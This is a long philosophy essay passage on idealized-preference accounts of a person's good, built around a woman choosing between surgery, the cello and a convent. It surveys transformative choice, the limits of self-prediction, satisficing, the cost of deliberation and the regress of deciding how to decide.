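Campbell expects every competent judge to agree, because how satisfying a life felt is a fact about that life. So it doesn't matter whether we idealize Ana at twenty or at fifty. Loeb's worry about boredom also disappears, since the judge lives each life as if for the first time, however often she repeats it. Campbell concedes to Rosati that nobody could fully appreciate a sadist's pleasures and a philanthropist's at once. But nobody can fully appreciate chocolate and strawberry at once either, and people still compare them.

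This is a good answer to a narrower question than Ana's. Campbell points out that someone's most satisfying possible life might be a serial killer's, and that she would probably not want it. Similarly, Ana might learn that convent life would satisfy her most and still care more about music. Campbell also says that if there were no fact about how satisfying a life is, the problem of conflicting judges would return, and that he knows of no adequate solution to it.

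In his 2006 doctoral thesis, Anton Tupa denies that the judge has to take up the viewpoint of each life. He thinks she could evaluate a life by knowing enough truths about it, and he doubts that knowing what something is like is itself a way of evaluating it. This is plausible for things Ana already cares about, since she can tell that a life of constant migraines would be bad without having had a migraine. It is less plausible for the person who has never tasted pineapple, who could read everything about the fruit and still not want it.

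The theory could also require less information. Murphy says a more modest information condition might escape Sobel's and Rosati's objections, although he prefers to drop such conditions and rely on what people actually desire. Norlin thinks Rosati might accept an account based on everything a person is *capable* of knowing. But Loeb objects to lowering the standard by counting only the science of the person's own day. If Ana had wanted to work with X-rays in 1896, she would not have known that they could cause cancer, even with the best information available.

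Another proposal keeps the conflicting selves and has them decide together as a parliament. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested this model in 2009 for people who are unsure which moral theory is right, and others have adapted it to the possible selves of one person. The members are versions of Ana who developed from different ages along different paths, and they can trade as well as vote. With the scores above, surgeon-Ana would lose only one point by supporting the cello over surgery. If cellist-Ana promised to volunteer at a hospital on Saturdays, surgeon-Ana might agree, and the cello would then beat both other careers.

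No member of this parliament knows all the lives, so some may misjudge the ones they don't know. The result also depends on how the members are chosen. If most of Ana's possible paths would drive her mad, most members chosen at random would be mad. Members might also vote for whatever makes the actual Ana more like themselves. These problems are serious if the vote is supposed to *define* what Ana values. But the adapted version comes from discussions of how an AI could estimate a person's values, and an estimate can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong.

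### Choices that change the chooser

The actual Ana has no parliament. She will choose one life, and living it will change her. Paul's 2014 book *Transformative Experience* discusses big decisions about experiences that both teach a person something she couldn't have learned otherwise and change what she wants. One example is having a first child. Before the birth, the parents can't know what it will be like to love that child, and afterwards they may no longer care about what they had feared losing.

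This undermines the usual method of imagining each outcome, deciding how good it would be, and choosing the best. Paul suggests that people can choose rationally by asking instead whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they will become. A woman can reasonably have a child because she wants that discovery, or decline to if she doesn't.

Two things limit how much this helps. Paul may underestimate what other people's reports can tell Ana, as the speed-dating experiment suggests. The proposal is also most useful when only one option is new. Surgery, the cello and the convent would all reveal something to Ana, so a wish for discovery gives her a reason to leave home but little help in choosing among the three.

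Edna Ullmann-Margalit had described the same kind of choice in *Big Decisions* (2006). A big decision, in her sense, transforms the person who makes it and can't be undone. The person knows this when she decides, and afterwards she remains aware of the option she rejected. Ullmann-Margalit mentions a man who put off having children because he didn't want to become boring, as his friends had when they became parents. He eventually had a child, became boring in just that way, and was happy. The change was a loss only by the standards he held before it, so it isn't obvious whether his future happiness should have reassured him beforehand or made the prospect worse.

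Richard Pettigrew gives both of them some weight in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). On his view, the value of an outcome is a weighted average of how much a person's past, present and future selves value it, where the future selves are those she would have in that outcome. Leaving out past selves for simplicity, suppose Ana now gives the cello 8 and surgery 5. She would later give the cellist's life 6 if she became a cellist, and the surgeon's life 9 if she became a surgeon. Let *w* be the weight of her present self and 1 − *w* the weight of her future self.

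- The cello is worth 8*w* + 6(1 − *w*), or 6 + 2*w*.
- Surgery is worth 5*w* + 9(1 − *w*), or 9 − 4*w*.

The two are equal when *w* is one half. If Ana's present self counts for more than her future self, she should play the cello, and if it counts for less, she should operate. The method makes it clear that her decision depends on the weight, but she still has to choose it, and Pettigrew doesn't think rationality requires a particular one.

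### Asking each self only about her own life

Bykvist would give no weight to what Ana thinks of a life she isn't leading. He argues for this from a conflict between two principles that both seem plausible. One is that a life is good for a person if and only if she would favour it while leading it. The other is that one life is better for her than another if she would prefer it whichever of the two she led.

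Suppose that living in town would make Ana gloomy and living in the country would make her cheerful. These are Bykvist's numbers, with zero meaning that she doesn't care either way:

| | Her attitude to town | Her attitude to the country |
|---|---|---|
| If she lived in town | 0 | −2 |
| If she lived in the country | 8 | 6 |

Ana would prefer the town wherever she lived, so by the second principle the town is better for her. But she would favour her life in the country while living there, and she would be indifferent to her life in town while living there. By the first principle, the country is good for her and the town isn't, so the town can't be better.

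Bykvist keeps the first principle and drops the second. To compare two lives, he asks how much the person would favour each one *while leading it*. These scores are on the diagonal of the table running from 0 to 6, and the country wins. In the earlier table of scores, the three Anas give their own lives 6, 7 and 9, so the convent wins, although the cello had the highest total. The ranking can't form a circle, because each life gets a single number and the lives are ranked by those numbers.

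He also explains why Ana shouldn't simply rely on whatever preferences she ends up having. Suppose a philosopher must choose between a post in Oxford and a career as a folk fiddler in Sweden, and will come to prefer whichever life he picks. If his actual preferences determine which life is better, then whichever one he picks is better, so he would need to know which he was going to pick before he could work out which to pick.

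One weakness of the diagonal is that nun-Ana might give her life a 9 only because the convent had slowly lowered her expectations until a warm bowl of soup delighted her. Sidgwick had the same worry about a life without regrets. Bykvist sets the problem aside by assuming that all the preferences in his tables are already rational, autonomous and authentic, so Ana can't use the diagonal to check whether nun-Ana's contentment meets those conditions. The diagonal also requires a common scale, as Pettigrew's average does. Bykvist suggests measuring how strongly each self prefers her life to something she is indifferent to, but he still has to compare the strength of one self's preference with another's.

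### Learning to want something

Paul and Ullmann-Margalit describe the change as something that happens to Ana after she decides. In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard describes people who work at changing what they value. A student might take a music-appreciation class because she doesn't yet love music but wants to. She may need a bar of chocolate to get through a symphony, but she isn't there only for the credit, and she knows her present reasons for listening are a poor version of the ones she hopes to have. Callard calls these reasons *proleptic* because they anticipate a value the person has only begun to grasp.

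Ana might enter the convent in this spirit, praying badly for years because she suspects there is something in prayer she can't yet see. No single moment then separates the old Ana from the new one. She can keep checking whether she is seeing it more clearly, which she couldn't do if she changed overnight.

Callard treats this as a kind of learning about value. That description fits best when people agree there is something to learn, as they mostly do about music. If Ana's brother thinks prayer is empty, he can describe the same ten years as Ana slowly talking herself into it.

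### Trying two lives in either order

The order in which Ana tries things could matter even if she tries everything. Suppose she starts out liking surgery and the cello equally, at 5 each. Her liking for whichever she tries first will rise by 3, because she will make friends there and pick up its habits. Her liking for the other will rise by only 1, because by then she will compare everything with the life she already knows.

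If Ana starts on the ward, she will end up giving surgery 8 and the cello 6, but if she starts in the orchestra, the scores will be reversed. This is *path dependence*, which means that the end state depends on the order of the steps that led to it. Both versions of Ana have tried both lives for the same length of time, so both pass Mill's test even though they disagree.

When she abandoned the ward after one bad month, she had too little evidence, and a few more months might have corrected her. More time won't correct any mistake she has made here, because it wouldn't be a mistake about what either life is like.

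Sobel's ice cream tester changed the order of the flavours so that no flavour always came after the toothpaste. Ana could do the same in imagination by working out where every order of lives would lead and taking the average. Two lives can be ordered in two ways, three in 6, and ten in 3,628,800. In this example the average is 7 for both careers. If the order distorts her judgment as toothpaste distorts taste, the average is the right answer, and Ana has no real preference. But each order may instead produce a woman with a settled and sincere preference, and then the average describes neither of the women Ana could become.

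### Insight or mere alteration

If some changes in Ana improve her judgement and others only alter it, a complete exploration should include just the improvements. Three imaginary cases show how hard it is to tell the two kinds apart.

Suppose a novel with no false statements or bad arguments turns most of its readers into egoists. Ana wants to relieve other people's pain, and she learns that if she read the book, she would stop wanting to. A fully informed Ana would presumably have read it. Afterwards, she would say she had seen through her old ideals, but her present self might say the book had brainwashed her.

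Or suppose that people spend a month in Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that produces any experience on demand, and come out convinced that only the bliss they felt inside matters. The machine affects the brain in much the same way as travel, good food and falling in love, only more strongly. They may have discovered how good bliss is or become addicted to it. We can't tell which from their testimony, since they would praise the machine either way.

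One possible test is whether the influence would have worked regardless of its content. If the novelist could have used the same tricks to make readers value something worthless, Ana has good reason to distrust the novel's influence. But she would also have loved a different home town if she had grown up there, and few people would call her love of her own town a defect. The novel might also pass the test, if egoism were the only view that could be made so convincing.

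Ana could instead ask whether she can say what she learned, and whether it bears on something she already cared about. Finding out that surgeons don't finish work at three would easily pass this test. The month in the machine probably fails it, which seems right to many people. Unfortunately, Callard's student might also fail it for her first few years, because she can't yet say what is good about the symphonies.

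On the evidential reading, the novel either helps Ana see her values or gets in the way, even if she can't tell which. On the constitutive reading, deciding whether to include the novel partly determines what she values, so she can't choose between procedures by checking which one gets her values right.

The hardest case is one in which the agent literally has full information. No human brain could hold every fact about every life, so this version of Ana has a brain the size of a galaxy. She recommends filling the world with tiny mirrors that bounce light in complicated patterns. The patterns aren't conscious, but she says they are a little like happiness, or perhaps like abstract jazz, and that she can't explain them any better to someone with such a small brain. The actual Ana would rather have a meadow full of puppies. The larger Ana tells her that this would be a dreadful mistake, and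 the actual Ana knows she would agree if her own brain grew that large.

Shemmer holds that advisors may recommend only what they can justify to the actual person. This rule would let Ana ignore the mirrors. It might also have let her, at age four, ignore anyone who told her she would one day love Bach's cello suites.

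## How much an agent can simulate, and when to stop

Ana could imagine far more lives with a brain the size of a galaxy, but logic would still prevent her from forecasting some of her own choices, so any survey of her choices would have to leave those forecasts out. Imagining lives also takes time that she could spend living one, which gives her a reason to end the survey early.

### A forecast that its subject reads

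Suppose a machine predicts whether Ana will become a surgeon or a cellist, and shows her its forecast. Ana dislikes being predictable, so she has resolved to do the opposite of whatever it predicts. If it predicts the cello, she becomes a surgeon, and vice versa. The machine therefore can't show her a true forecast, however much it knows about her. It could still predict her choice accurately if it kept the forecast hidden from her.

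The essay *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes a similar rebel called Bob, and a machine that is right 99 per cent of the time about what he does when he hasn't seen its predictions. Three assumptions can't all be true: the machine always predicts accurately, Bob always defies the prediction he receives, and someone shows him the prediction. Bob doesn't toss coins, so randomness doesn't make him unpredictable. The essay suggests that we may have to accept some inaccurate predictions, and that this needn't worry us much, because the prediction helps cause what Bob does.

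Most people are less contrary than Bob. Suppose Ana would become a surgeon if she read "cellist" and a nun if she read either "surgeon" or "nun". Then "nun" is the only forecast that would be true after she read it. She could respond to the three possible forecasts in 27 ways, since she has three choices after reading each one. In 8 of these, every forecast would be false, and in the other 19 at least one would be true. But a forecast that comes true in this way may reveal little about her values, because she might have become a cellist if the machine had printed nothing.

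Ana could also predict her own choice. If she predicts that she will choose the cello but is contrary enough to switch, her prediction is wrong. Perhaps she always predicts correctly after deciding but before acting, in which case she could never defy her prediction. But that prediction would come too late to help her decide.

None of this requires Ana's choices to be uncaused. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, point out that if the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, an observer outside the universe could in principle predict all of it, but it doesn't follow that a part of the universe could. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) denies that the paradox has any implications for whether deterministic systems are predictable. Ana doesn't need to settle that dispute, because she is inside the universe and reads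 her own forecasts.

### A simulation that contains itself

Even if Ana had no wish to rebel, she would have trouble simulating her own deliberation exactly. Running the simulation is part of her deliberation, so the simulation has to include a simulated Ana running a simulation, which has to include another, and so on without end. If each Ana waits for the simulation she is running to finish, none of them ever gets a result.

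A faster computer doesn't help. Suppose Ana needs ten minutes of ordinary thought as well as the simulation, and her computer simulates her at twice her normal speed. Her deliberation would apparently take twenty minutes, ten for the thought and ten for the simulation. But the simulated Ana also runs a simulation, which would have to cover the same twenty minutes in five, and the one inside that would have to do so in two and a half. The computer would have to complete infinitely many simulations before Ana could read the answer.

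The difficulty is running the simulation to the end. A computer program, at least, can have a full description of itself, and programmers have written many short programs that print their own text. Ana might also be able to predict her choice without simulating every step, just as astronomers can calculate a gas planet's orbit without tracking each molecule.

### Why no shortcut always works

Lloyd (2013) argues in *A Turing test for free will* that there is no general shortcut. He treats every decision-maker as a *Turing machine*, an idealized computer that follows fixed rules and has unlimited memory. He assumes that such a machine could simulate the laws of physics, so he applies his results to people, and even to a dog deciding whether to fight or flee.

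Without a deadline, a decider might think forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Lloyd adapts the proof to show that no method can determine in every case whether a decider will reach a decision.

Most real decisions have deadlines, so Lloyd gives a second argument in which deciders answer yes or no within a time limit, and silence counts as no. Imagine a table of every such decider's answer to every question. Its top corner might look like this:

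| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Decider 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Decider 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |

Suppose some method could always work out any entry within the time limit. We could then build a contrary decider. Asked question 1, she works out what decider 1 would say and says the opposite. Asked question 2, she contradicts decider 2, and so on down the diagonal, so her answers begin no, yes, no. She disagrees with every decider in the table about at least one question, so she isn't in the table. But she answers within the time limit, so she must be in it. This is a contradiction, and the method therefore can't exist. Any general method for predicting decisions must sometimes take longer than the deciders themselves. (A slower method does exist, since we could run each decider until the deadline and see what it says.)

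Lloyd applies the same reasoning to a decider who answers questions about her own future decisions. He concludes that it is "less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself".

The slogan overstates Lloyd's proof, which rules out only a method that is fast for every decider and every question. A fast method may still work for Ana and her careers. Lloyd's own example is a restaurant in Santa Fe where, for years, he would study the menu, feel that anything was possible, and then order half a plate of chile rellenos. His wife always knew what he would order. Ana's sister may know just as well that Ana will go back to the cello.

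In *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, Krumm and Müller (2021) think that speed matters less than what a prediction has to contain. They imagine a cook, John, who sometimes makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup in memory of his late Canadian wife. A computer locked in a safe simulates John and his apartment overnight and correctly predicts that he will make the omelette. They ask whether the computer had to "think about" his wife, in some sense, to get the right answer, and it seems irrelevant to that question whether the computer finished before or after breakfast.

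Krumm and Müller conjecture that for most processes, any successful prediction has to reproduce the process more or less step by step. They haven't proved this, and it is hard to state precisely. If they are right and Ana's deliberation is typical, a computer would have to work through something like her reasons to predict her choice reliably.

### Predicting a choice while making it

The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi think that deliberation "crowds out" prediction, as Levi puts it, even when the agent isn't contrary and has plenty of time. On the weak version of this thesis, Ana must regard each of her options as a serious possibility while she is choosing, so she can't be certain which she will take. On the strong version, she shouldn't assign her options any probabilities at all, such as 70 per cent to the cello.

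Decision theorists often measure someone's probabilities by asking what they would pay for a bet, and Levi (2007) argues from this method in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. Suppose Ana prefers the cello to surgery and can have either. Someone offers her a bet that pays $100 if she chooses the cello. At any price below $100, she can make a profit by buying the bet and then choosing the cello. If the price she would pay measures her confidence, she is already certain that she will choose the cello. But then surgery isn't a serious possibility for her, and she has nothing left to choose.

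Liu and Price (2019) explain in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* that a bet like this adds a prize for playing the cello. The price Ana would pay for the bet is evidence about what she wants, but not about how likely she is to play.

The decision theorist James Joyce replies that this makes the probabilities hard to measure but not incoherent. In his model, Ana becomes more confident that she will decide on the cello as it comes to look better to her, and she has decided once she is certain. Her belief is justified because it makes itself true. But Joyce accepts that "I will probably do it, so I should" is always bad reasoning. He also thinks that an agent is free to ignore any evidence about what she is likely to do while she is deliberating.

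Alan Hájek rejects the thesis altogether in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). In one of his examples, quoted in Liu and Price's *Heart of DARCness* (2019), a man is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and believes his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't assign a probability to going there, he can't assign one to her worrying either, which seems absurd. Hájek also finds it odd that onlookers should be allowed to predict a person's choice when she is not, even though she usually knows more about herself than they do.

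Liu and Price think such gaps are ordinary. A satnav shows no route while it is recalculating. If Miss Marple was 75 per cent sure that the butler did it and is now weighing new evidence, it would be misleading to say she is still 75 per cent sure. They think much of the dispute is about which states of mind to call beliefs.

Levi's position supports that diagnosis. He accepts that Ana could have probabilities for her options without contradicting herself, but objects that they would be useless to her in deliberating. Joyce agrees that they can't justify her choice. So neither would accept the fact that she will probably choose the cello as a reason to choose it. Her sister's prediction might still help by reminding her how much she loves music, but then the music is her reason for choosing the cello.

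### An agent who knows everything she will do

In *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, Baker argues against theories that explain what people have reason to do by what an omniscient and perfectly rational version of them would do or advise. An omniscient agent would know every future event with certainty, including her own actions, which she could deduce from the laws of nature and the state of her brain. Baker argues that nobody can rationally deliberate about whether to do something if she is already certain, on grounds like these, that she will do it. But a perfectly rational agent must be able to deliberate, so no agent can be both omniscient and perfectly rational.

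The agent might set aside what she knows about her future actions while she deliberates, much as Baker ignores his students' taste in music when he grades their papers. Baker replies that this makes sense only if the knowledge is irrelevant or likely to mislead, and the theories he is attacking provide no way to tell which knowledge is irrelevant until the ideal agent has chosen. An archer can sensibly aim into the wind to hit a bull's-eye, but not if the bull's-eye is defined as wherever a perfectly straight shot would land.

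A philosopher could also settle for a nearly perfect agent. Baker thinks she could fall short of perfection in at least three ways. She could be ignorant of her own future actions, unable to control her motives by deliberating, or slightly inconsistent. These agents might give different advice, and he sees no obvious reason to prefer one of them.

Baker doesn't claim to have refuted accounts of a person's good such as Railton's, and they seem less exposed to the problem of predicting oneself. To want the thirsty Lonnie to drink clear fluids, the informed Lonnie needs to know about dehydration but hardly anything about his own future. The problem returns if the advice depends on what the informed self would do. Suppose Ana is deciding whether to take a pill that would make her fully informed. Her advisor, who is her fully informed self, has to consider what a fully informed Ana would do next,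 which amounts to predicting herself.

### What an agent can still simulate

These arguments apply only to a choice the agent is making now, so she can still predict her choices at other times. In 1929 the philosopher Frank Ramsey noticed that a person can treat her own future action as a question of fact and ask, "Shall I be able to keep it up?", though he thought she could do so only by dissociating herself from her future self. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) also defends some use of self-prediction in deliberation. If Ana knows that she skips early rehearsals whenever she has to cross the city, she can take this into account when she decides where to live, though she would still be responsible for skipping them.

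Ana can also simulate versions of herself who aren't making her present choice:

- an *earlier* Ana, such as last week's, who hadn't yet read any forecast
- a *simpler* Ana, who thinks about her careers but doesn't run simulations
- a *hypothetical* Ana, who has to choose after the convent has closed

None of these simulations has to contain itself, because the simulated Ana doesn't read the result. But this means the result describes someone slightly different from the actual Ana, who does read it. If the simulated Ana would choose the cello, the actual Ana knows that when she makes her own choice. This will often make no difference, since a woman who loves music is unlikely to give it up because a simulation predicted she would choose it. But a survey of *all* her choices would have to include the choice she makes after reading the survey. She can't always have a true forecast of that choice,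 and has to make it herself.

### Counting the paths

Suppose Ana ignores that last choice and simulates everything else. Suppose also that she makes only one choice a week, between two options, such as practising on Sunday or visiting her parents. There are 2 possible paths after one week, 4 after two weeks, and 2⁵², or about 4.5 quadrillion, after a year. A computer that simulated a million paths every second would take about 143 years to simulate all the paths for that one year.

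A computer a thousand times faster would finish in 52 days. But each extra week of choices doubles the work, so in 143 years the faster computer could cover only about ten more weeks than the slower one. The number of possible paths through forty years of weekly choices has 627 digits.

Ana may not need to follow every path separately. If all that matters is how many Sundays she has practised, the year has only 53 possible outcomes, from no sessions to 52, and working through them week by week would involve only 1,431 different situations. This works only if paths with the same total leave her in the same state. If her tastes are path-dependent, as they were when her liking for each career depended on which she tried first, two paths with the same number of sessions may leave her with different tastes, and she can't treat them as one. Exploration therefore takes the most computation for an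 agent whose experiences change her most.

She could also discard whole branches as soon as they look bad. This would save a lot of work, but she might discard a life she would have loved because its first month was bad.

### Taking the first option that is good enough

If Ana can't examine everything, she could set a standard in advance and take the first option that meets it. The economist Herbert Simon described this method in 1955, with the example of someone selling a house who decides what price would be acceptable. He soon named it *satisficing*. During the search, the standard tends to rise if good options are easy to find and to fall if they are scarce.

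Mongin (2000) explains in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?* that Simon objected to the usual model of a perfectly rational chooser because it leaves out the chooser's own effort in finding the best option. Once we count that effort, satisficing may be more rational than looking for the best option, though Simon didn't reject the latter in all cases.

People seem to search like this at least some of the time. In 2011 the economists Andrew Caplin, Mark Dean and Daniel Martin published an experiment in which participants chose between sums of money written out as strings of additions and subtractions. The best option was the largest sum, but finding it took effort. By recording which option each person would have taken at different moments, they found that most people examined the options in turn and stopped when they found one that was high enough. Because the participants were searching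 for the most money, the experiment only shows how people look for something they already value.

Satisficing makes it hard to infer Ana's values from her choices. Suppose she would score the cello at 90, surgery at 75 and the convent at 72, and accepts anything above 70. She considers careers in the order of a school leaflet, which lists surgeon, then cellist, then nun. She will choose surgery whenever it is available, and the cello over the convent when it isn't. The choices in her notebook would be consistent and fit a ranking of surgeon first, cellist second and nun third. But that ranking comes from the order of the leaflet, since all three careers are good enough for her, and nobody could tell from the notebook that she would like the cello best.

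### Counting the cost of thinking

Simon's method doesn't tell Ana how high to set the standard. At 50 she may miss much better lives, and at 99 she may search for decades. I. J. Good's theorem that information can't hurt doesn't help either, because it applies only when getting the information takes no effort, and thinking takes effort. In the early 1970s Good distinguished ordinary rationality, which maximizes expected utility, from "type II" rationality, which does so after allowing for the effort of thinking. If Ana is rational in the second sense, she may knowingly leave a question unresolved when resolving it would take more effort than a better answer is worth.

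The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out how to apply this idea to individual steps of thought, in research from around 1990 on programs that play games and solve problems. Let Q(*a*) be Ana's present estimate of how good option *a* is, and let Q_c(*a*) be her estimate after some further piece of thinking, *c*. In its simplest form, the *value of computation* is

VOC(*c*) = E[maxₐ Q_c(*a*)] − maxₐ Q(*a*) − cost(*c*).

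This is the value of information again, minus what Ana loses by thinking longer. Here she learns by thinking instead of by trying something. If the result is positive, she should keep thinking.

Suppose Ana rates surgery at 60 and the cello at 55, and expects that an evening spent imagining orchestral life is equally likely to raise the cello to 75 or lower it to 35. She would choose the cello in the first case and surgery in the second, for an average of 67.5. That is 7.5 points more than choosing surgery now, so she should spend the evening thinking if the time and effort are worth less than 7.5 points to her.

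Judging each step of thinking by itself can be a mistake. Suppose Ana's estimate for the cello starts at 40, surgery is known to be 60, and each evening of thought raises or lowers the cello's estimate by 15 with equal chances. One evening can raise it to 55 at most, which won't change her choice, so under the formula Ana should stop. But two good evenings would raise it to 70, which is 10 better than surgery. The chance of this is 1 in 4, so it adds 2.5 points on average. If each evening of thought takes away 0.5 points and she gives up after a bad first one, she expects to lose 0.75 points to thinking. Planning for two evenings is therefore worthwhile, even though the first is worthless alone. To avoid this mistake, she has to compare whole plans of thinking, which itself takes more thought.

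Since about 2015, the psychologists Thomas Griffiths and Falk Lieder and their colleagues have developed a similar idea into a theory of human thinking called *resource-rational analysis*. They ask which way of thinking would work best for someone with limited time and a limited brain, then test whether people think that way. Some thinking that looks irrational might then be a sensible use of limited effort.

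In 2014, Edward Vul and three colleagues considered a person who decides, as Ana does, by imagining possible outcomes one at a time. Suppose the cello is better in 70 per cent of the futures she imagines, and that this matches the real chance that it is better for her. If she imagines one future and follows it, she chooses correctly 58 per cent of the time. If she imagines three and follows the majority, the figure is about 61 per cent. With unlimited imagining, it would reach only 70 per cent. The first imagined future raises her chances by 8 points compared with guessing, and the next two together add a little over 3. Someone with many small decisions to make may do best by imagining one future for each.

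An agent choosing a career should simulate more than one future. The calculation also shows that a single quick choice can be weak evidence of what an agent values. If Ana follows the first future that occurs to her, she will choose surgery three times in ten, even though her values and beliefs are the same as when she chooses the cello.

### When to stop looking

In 1979 the economist Martin Weitzman found an exact rule for one kind of search. He imagined a row of closed boxes, each with a prize inside. Opening a box costs a fee and reveals its prize. The searcher can stop whenever she likes and keep the best prize she has found.

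Suppose Ana can look into any number of possible lives. Each look reveals a score, and every score from 0 to 100 is equally likely. If the best score so far is *z*, the chance that the next look beats it is (100 − *z*)/100, and a score that beats it does so by (100 − *z*)/2 on average. The expected gain from another look is these two figures multiplied together:

(100 − *z*)² / 200.

She should stop when this is no more than the cost of a look.

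- *If each look costs 2*, she should stop at the first score of 80 or more. At 80 she has a 20 per cent chance of doing better, by 10 points on average, so another look would gain her exactly what it costs. One score in five is at least 80, so she will need 5 looks on average.
- *If each look costs 0.5*, she should hold out for 90. There she has a 10 per cent chance of gaining an average of 5 points, which again equals the cost. She will need 10 looks on average.

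If each look takes 2 points off her final score, she accepts a score of 90 on average and loses 10 points to looking, which leaves her with 80. If she had to fix the number of looks in advance, her best choice would be 6, which would leave her with only about 73.7 on average. She would have to keep looking after finding a very good score, and stop after six looks even if all the scores were bad. So she does better to decide in advance what score she would accept than how many times to look.

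This is satisficing with a standard calculated from the effort of looking. The standard doesn't depend on how many options remain. If Ana has only three careers to look into, she should still stop at the first score of 80 or more. There is about a 51 per cent chance that none will reach 80, in which case she looks at all three and takes the best.

Options can also differ in their costs and in their range of possible scores. Under Weitzman's rule, the agent works out how high a score it would already need to have for a look at each option to be only just worth the cost. It then starts with the option for which that score is highest. Suppose a look at any career costs 1 point. The convent has a 1 in 10 chance of scoring 100 and otherwise scores 0, while surgery is equally likely to score anything from 60 to 80. The rule gives 90 for the convent and about 73.7 for surgery, so Ana should look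 at the convent first, although its average score is 10 and surgery's is 70. If the convent scores 100, she can stop without looking at surgery. The advantage is small, because she can expect 71.1 points after costs if she starts with the convent and 71.0 if she starts with surgery.

Weitzman's searcher must open a box to keep its prize, but people often choose a career without trying it. Suppose Ana could look at the convent and, if it scored 0, take surgery without looking at it. She would save the effort of a look and could expect 72. The economist Laura Doval showed in 2018 that Weitzman's rule doesn't always give the best plan when the searcher can take an unopened box.

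Each look also has to give Ana a definite score, which assumes she can already tell how much she values what she sees. Before she starts, she has to know how the scores are spread and how many points to subtract for each look. If the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and each look subtracts 2 points, she should stop when she finds a score of 80. If they are spread evenly from 0 to 200, she should keep looking until she finds a score of about 172. She can't tell from a first score of 80 which range the scores come from.

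## The regress of deciding how to decide

Before using the stopping rule, Ana could try to find out how the scores are spread. She would then have to decide which method to use and how long to spend on it. She faced the same problem at the kitchen table, when her brother told her to use the better of two methods and she asked what standard would make one of them better.

Her complaint amounts to an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

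1. A choice is rational only if the agent had already rationally chosen the method by which she made it.
2. Choosing a method is itself a choice, which the agent makes by some method.
3. No finite agent can complete an endless series of choices.
4. So no finite agent ever chooses rationally.

Because of the word "already", Ana can't escape the regress by using one method throughout, such as always following her strongest feeling. Using that feeling to choose how to pick a career is a separate event that has to happen before she uses it to pick one, and another event has to happen before that.

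Hardly anyone accepts the conclusion, since people seem to choose rationally when, for example, they take an umbrella because it is raining. The dispute is over which premise to give up. Lin (2014), in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, observes that in daily life people eventually stop moving to higher-order decisions. The problem, as Lin sees it, is what would make it *rational* to stop there. If Ana stops because dinner is ready, that explains why she stopped but doesn't justify it.

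### From planning to the cost of thinking

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle argued against the view that an action is intelligent only if the person intelligently planned it first. Planning can also be silly or shrewd, so on this view shrewd planning would need earlier shrewd planning, and so on forever. Ryle thought this regress made the view absurd.

The statistician Leonard Savage met a similar problem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). His theory follows the proverb "look before you leap". Taken literally, the proverb would have Ana choose today a single policy for her whole life, covering everything that might happen. Savage called this ridiculous because nobody could plan even a picnic that way. He recommended applying the theory to a *small world*, a simplified situation with few enough possibilities to think through. Ana's menu of three careers is a small world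 that leaves out the chance that she will injure a finger or fall in love with someone from Norway.

Savage could not give general principles for choosing a small world, and suspected that the choice was a matter of judgement and experience. Anyone who accepts the first premise will want to know whether Ana chose her small world rationally.

*How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman 1991) opens by quoting a related puzzle that Savage raised in 1967. Someone has to bet on a remote digit of π. The digit follows logically from things she already knows, so the standard theory requires her to bet as if she had worked it out, even if working it out would cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking without paradox.

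An agent that tries to include the effort of thinking in its decision problem faces a regress, which the economist John Conlisk discussed in *Why Bounded Rationality?* (1996). The enlarged problem is usually harder than the original, and it leaves out the effort of solving the enlarged problem itself. Adding that effort creates a third problem, which is harder still and has the same gap.

### When an endless series does harm

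Suppose Ana spends eight hours choosing a career, four hours choosing how to choose it, two hours choosing how to do that, and so on. After *n* levels she has spent 16 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) hours, so the total stays below 16 hours, twice what she spent on the first level, however many levels she adds. If every level takes eight hours instead, ten levels take 80 hours, and the total grows without limit as she adds more.

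The total stays under 80 hours even if each level takes nine-tenths as long as the one below, rather than half. Mongin uses the same idea against the view that an endless series of reasoning would obviously take forever. Each stage might take very little time, as in the ancient puzzles about whether a runner can cross infinitely many ever smaller distances.

But Ana can't think arbitrarily fast. After nineteen halvings, eight hours become about a twentieth of a second, too short to weigh anything up. The first premise also requires her to begin at the highest level, and there isn't one. Shrinking deliberation times therefore don't refute the third premise. They would help someone who could work out where the series was heading without going through every step.

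By Mongin's test, a regress is harmless if, from some level on, every level leads to the same decision, because Ana then loses nothing by ignoring the levels after that. If the levels alternate between surgery and the cello forever, the regress is harmful even when each level takes half as much effort as the one below.

He uses this test to argue that Ryle was too quick. In game theory, the rules of a game are *common knowledge* if every player knows them, every player knows that every player knows them, and so on without end. Nobody thinks this makes common knowledge absurd. Mongin is right that endlessness alone is no objection. However, the layers of common knowledge are facts that can all hold at once, whereas Ryle was describing acts of planning, each of which has to finish before the next can start. Ryle's objection still works against someone who believes in all those acts.

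To show how answers might fail to settle, Mongin adapts a model from his 1988 work with Bernard Walliser. A firm decides how much to produce, and the best amount depends on the wage. For simplicity, suppose it should hire 60 workers if wages are low and 40 if they are high. The firm employs programmers to work this out and pays them the same wage as its workers. Mongin assumes that a rule costs more to run if it contains a larger number of different decisions.

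If wages are in fact high, the rule "always hire 40" gives the right answer with less effort than the rule with two answers, so the firm should switch to it. But the firm needed a rule for picking "always hire 40" over "always hire 60", and that rule also has two answers, one for each wage. At the next level, a rule with one answer would take less effort and replace it, and so on. The regress ends only if the same number of workers is best at every wage.

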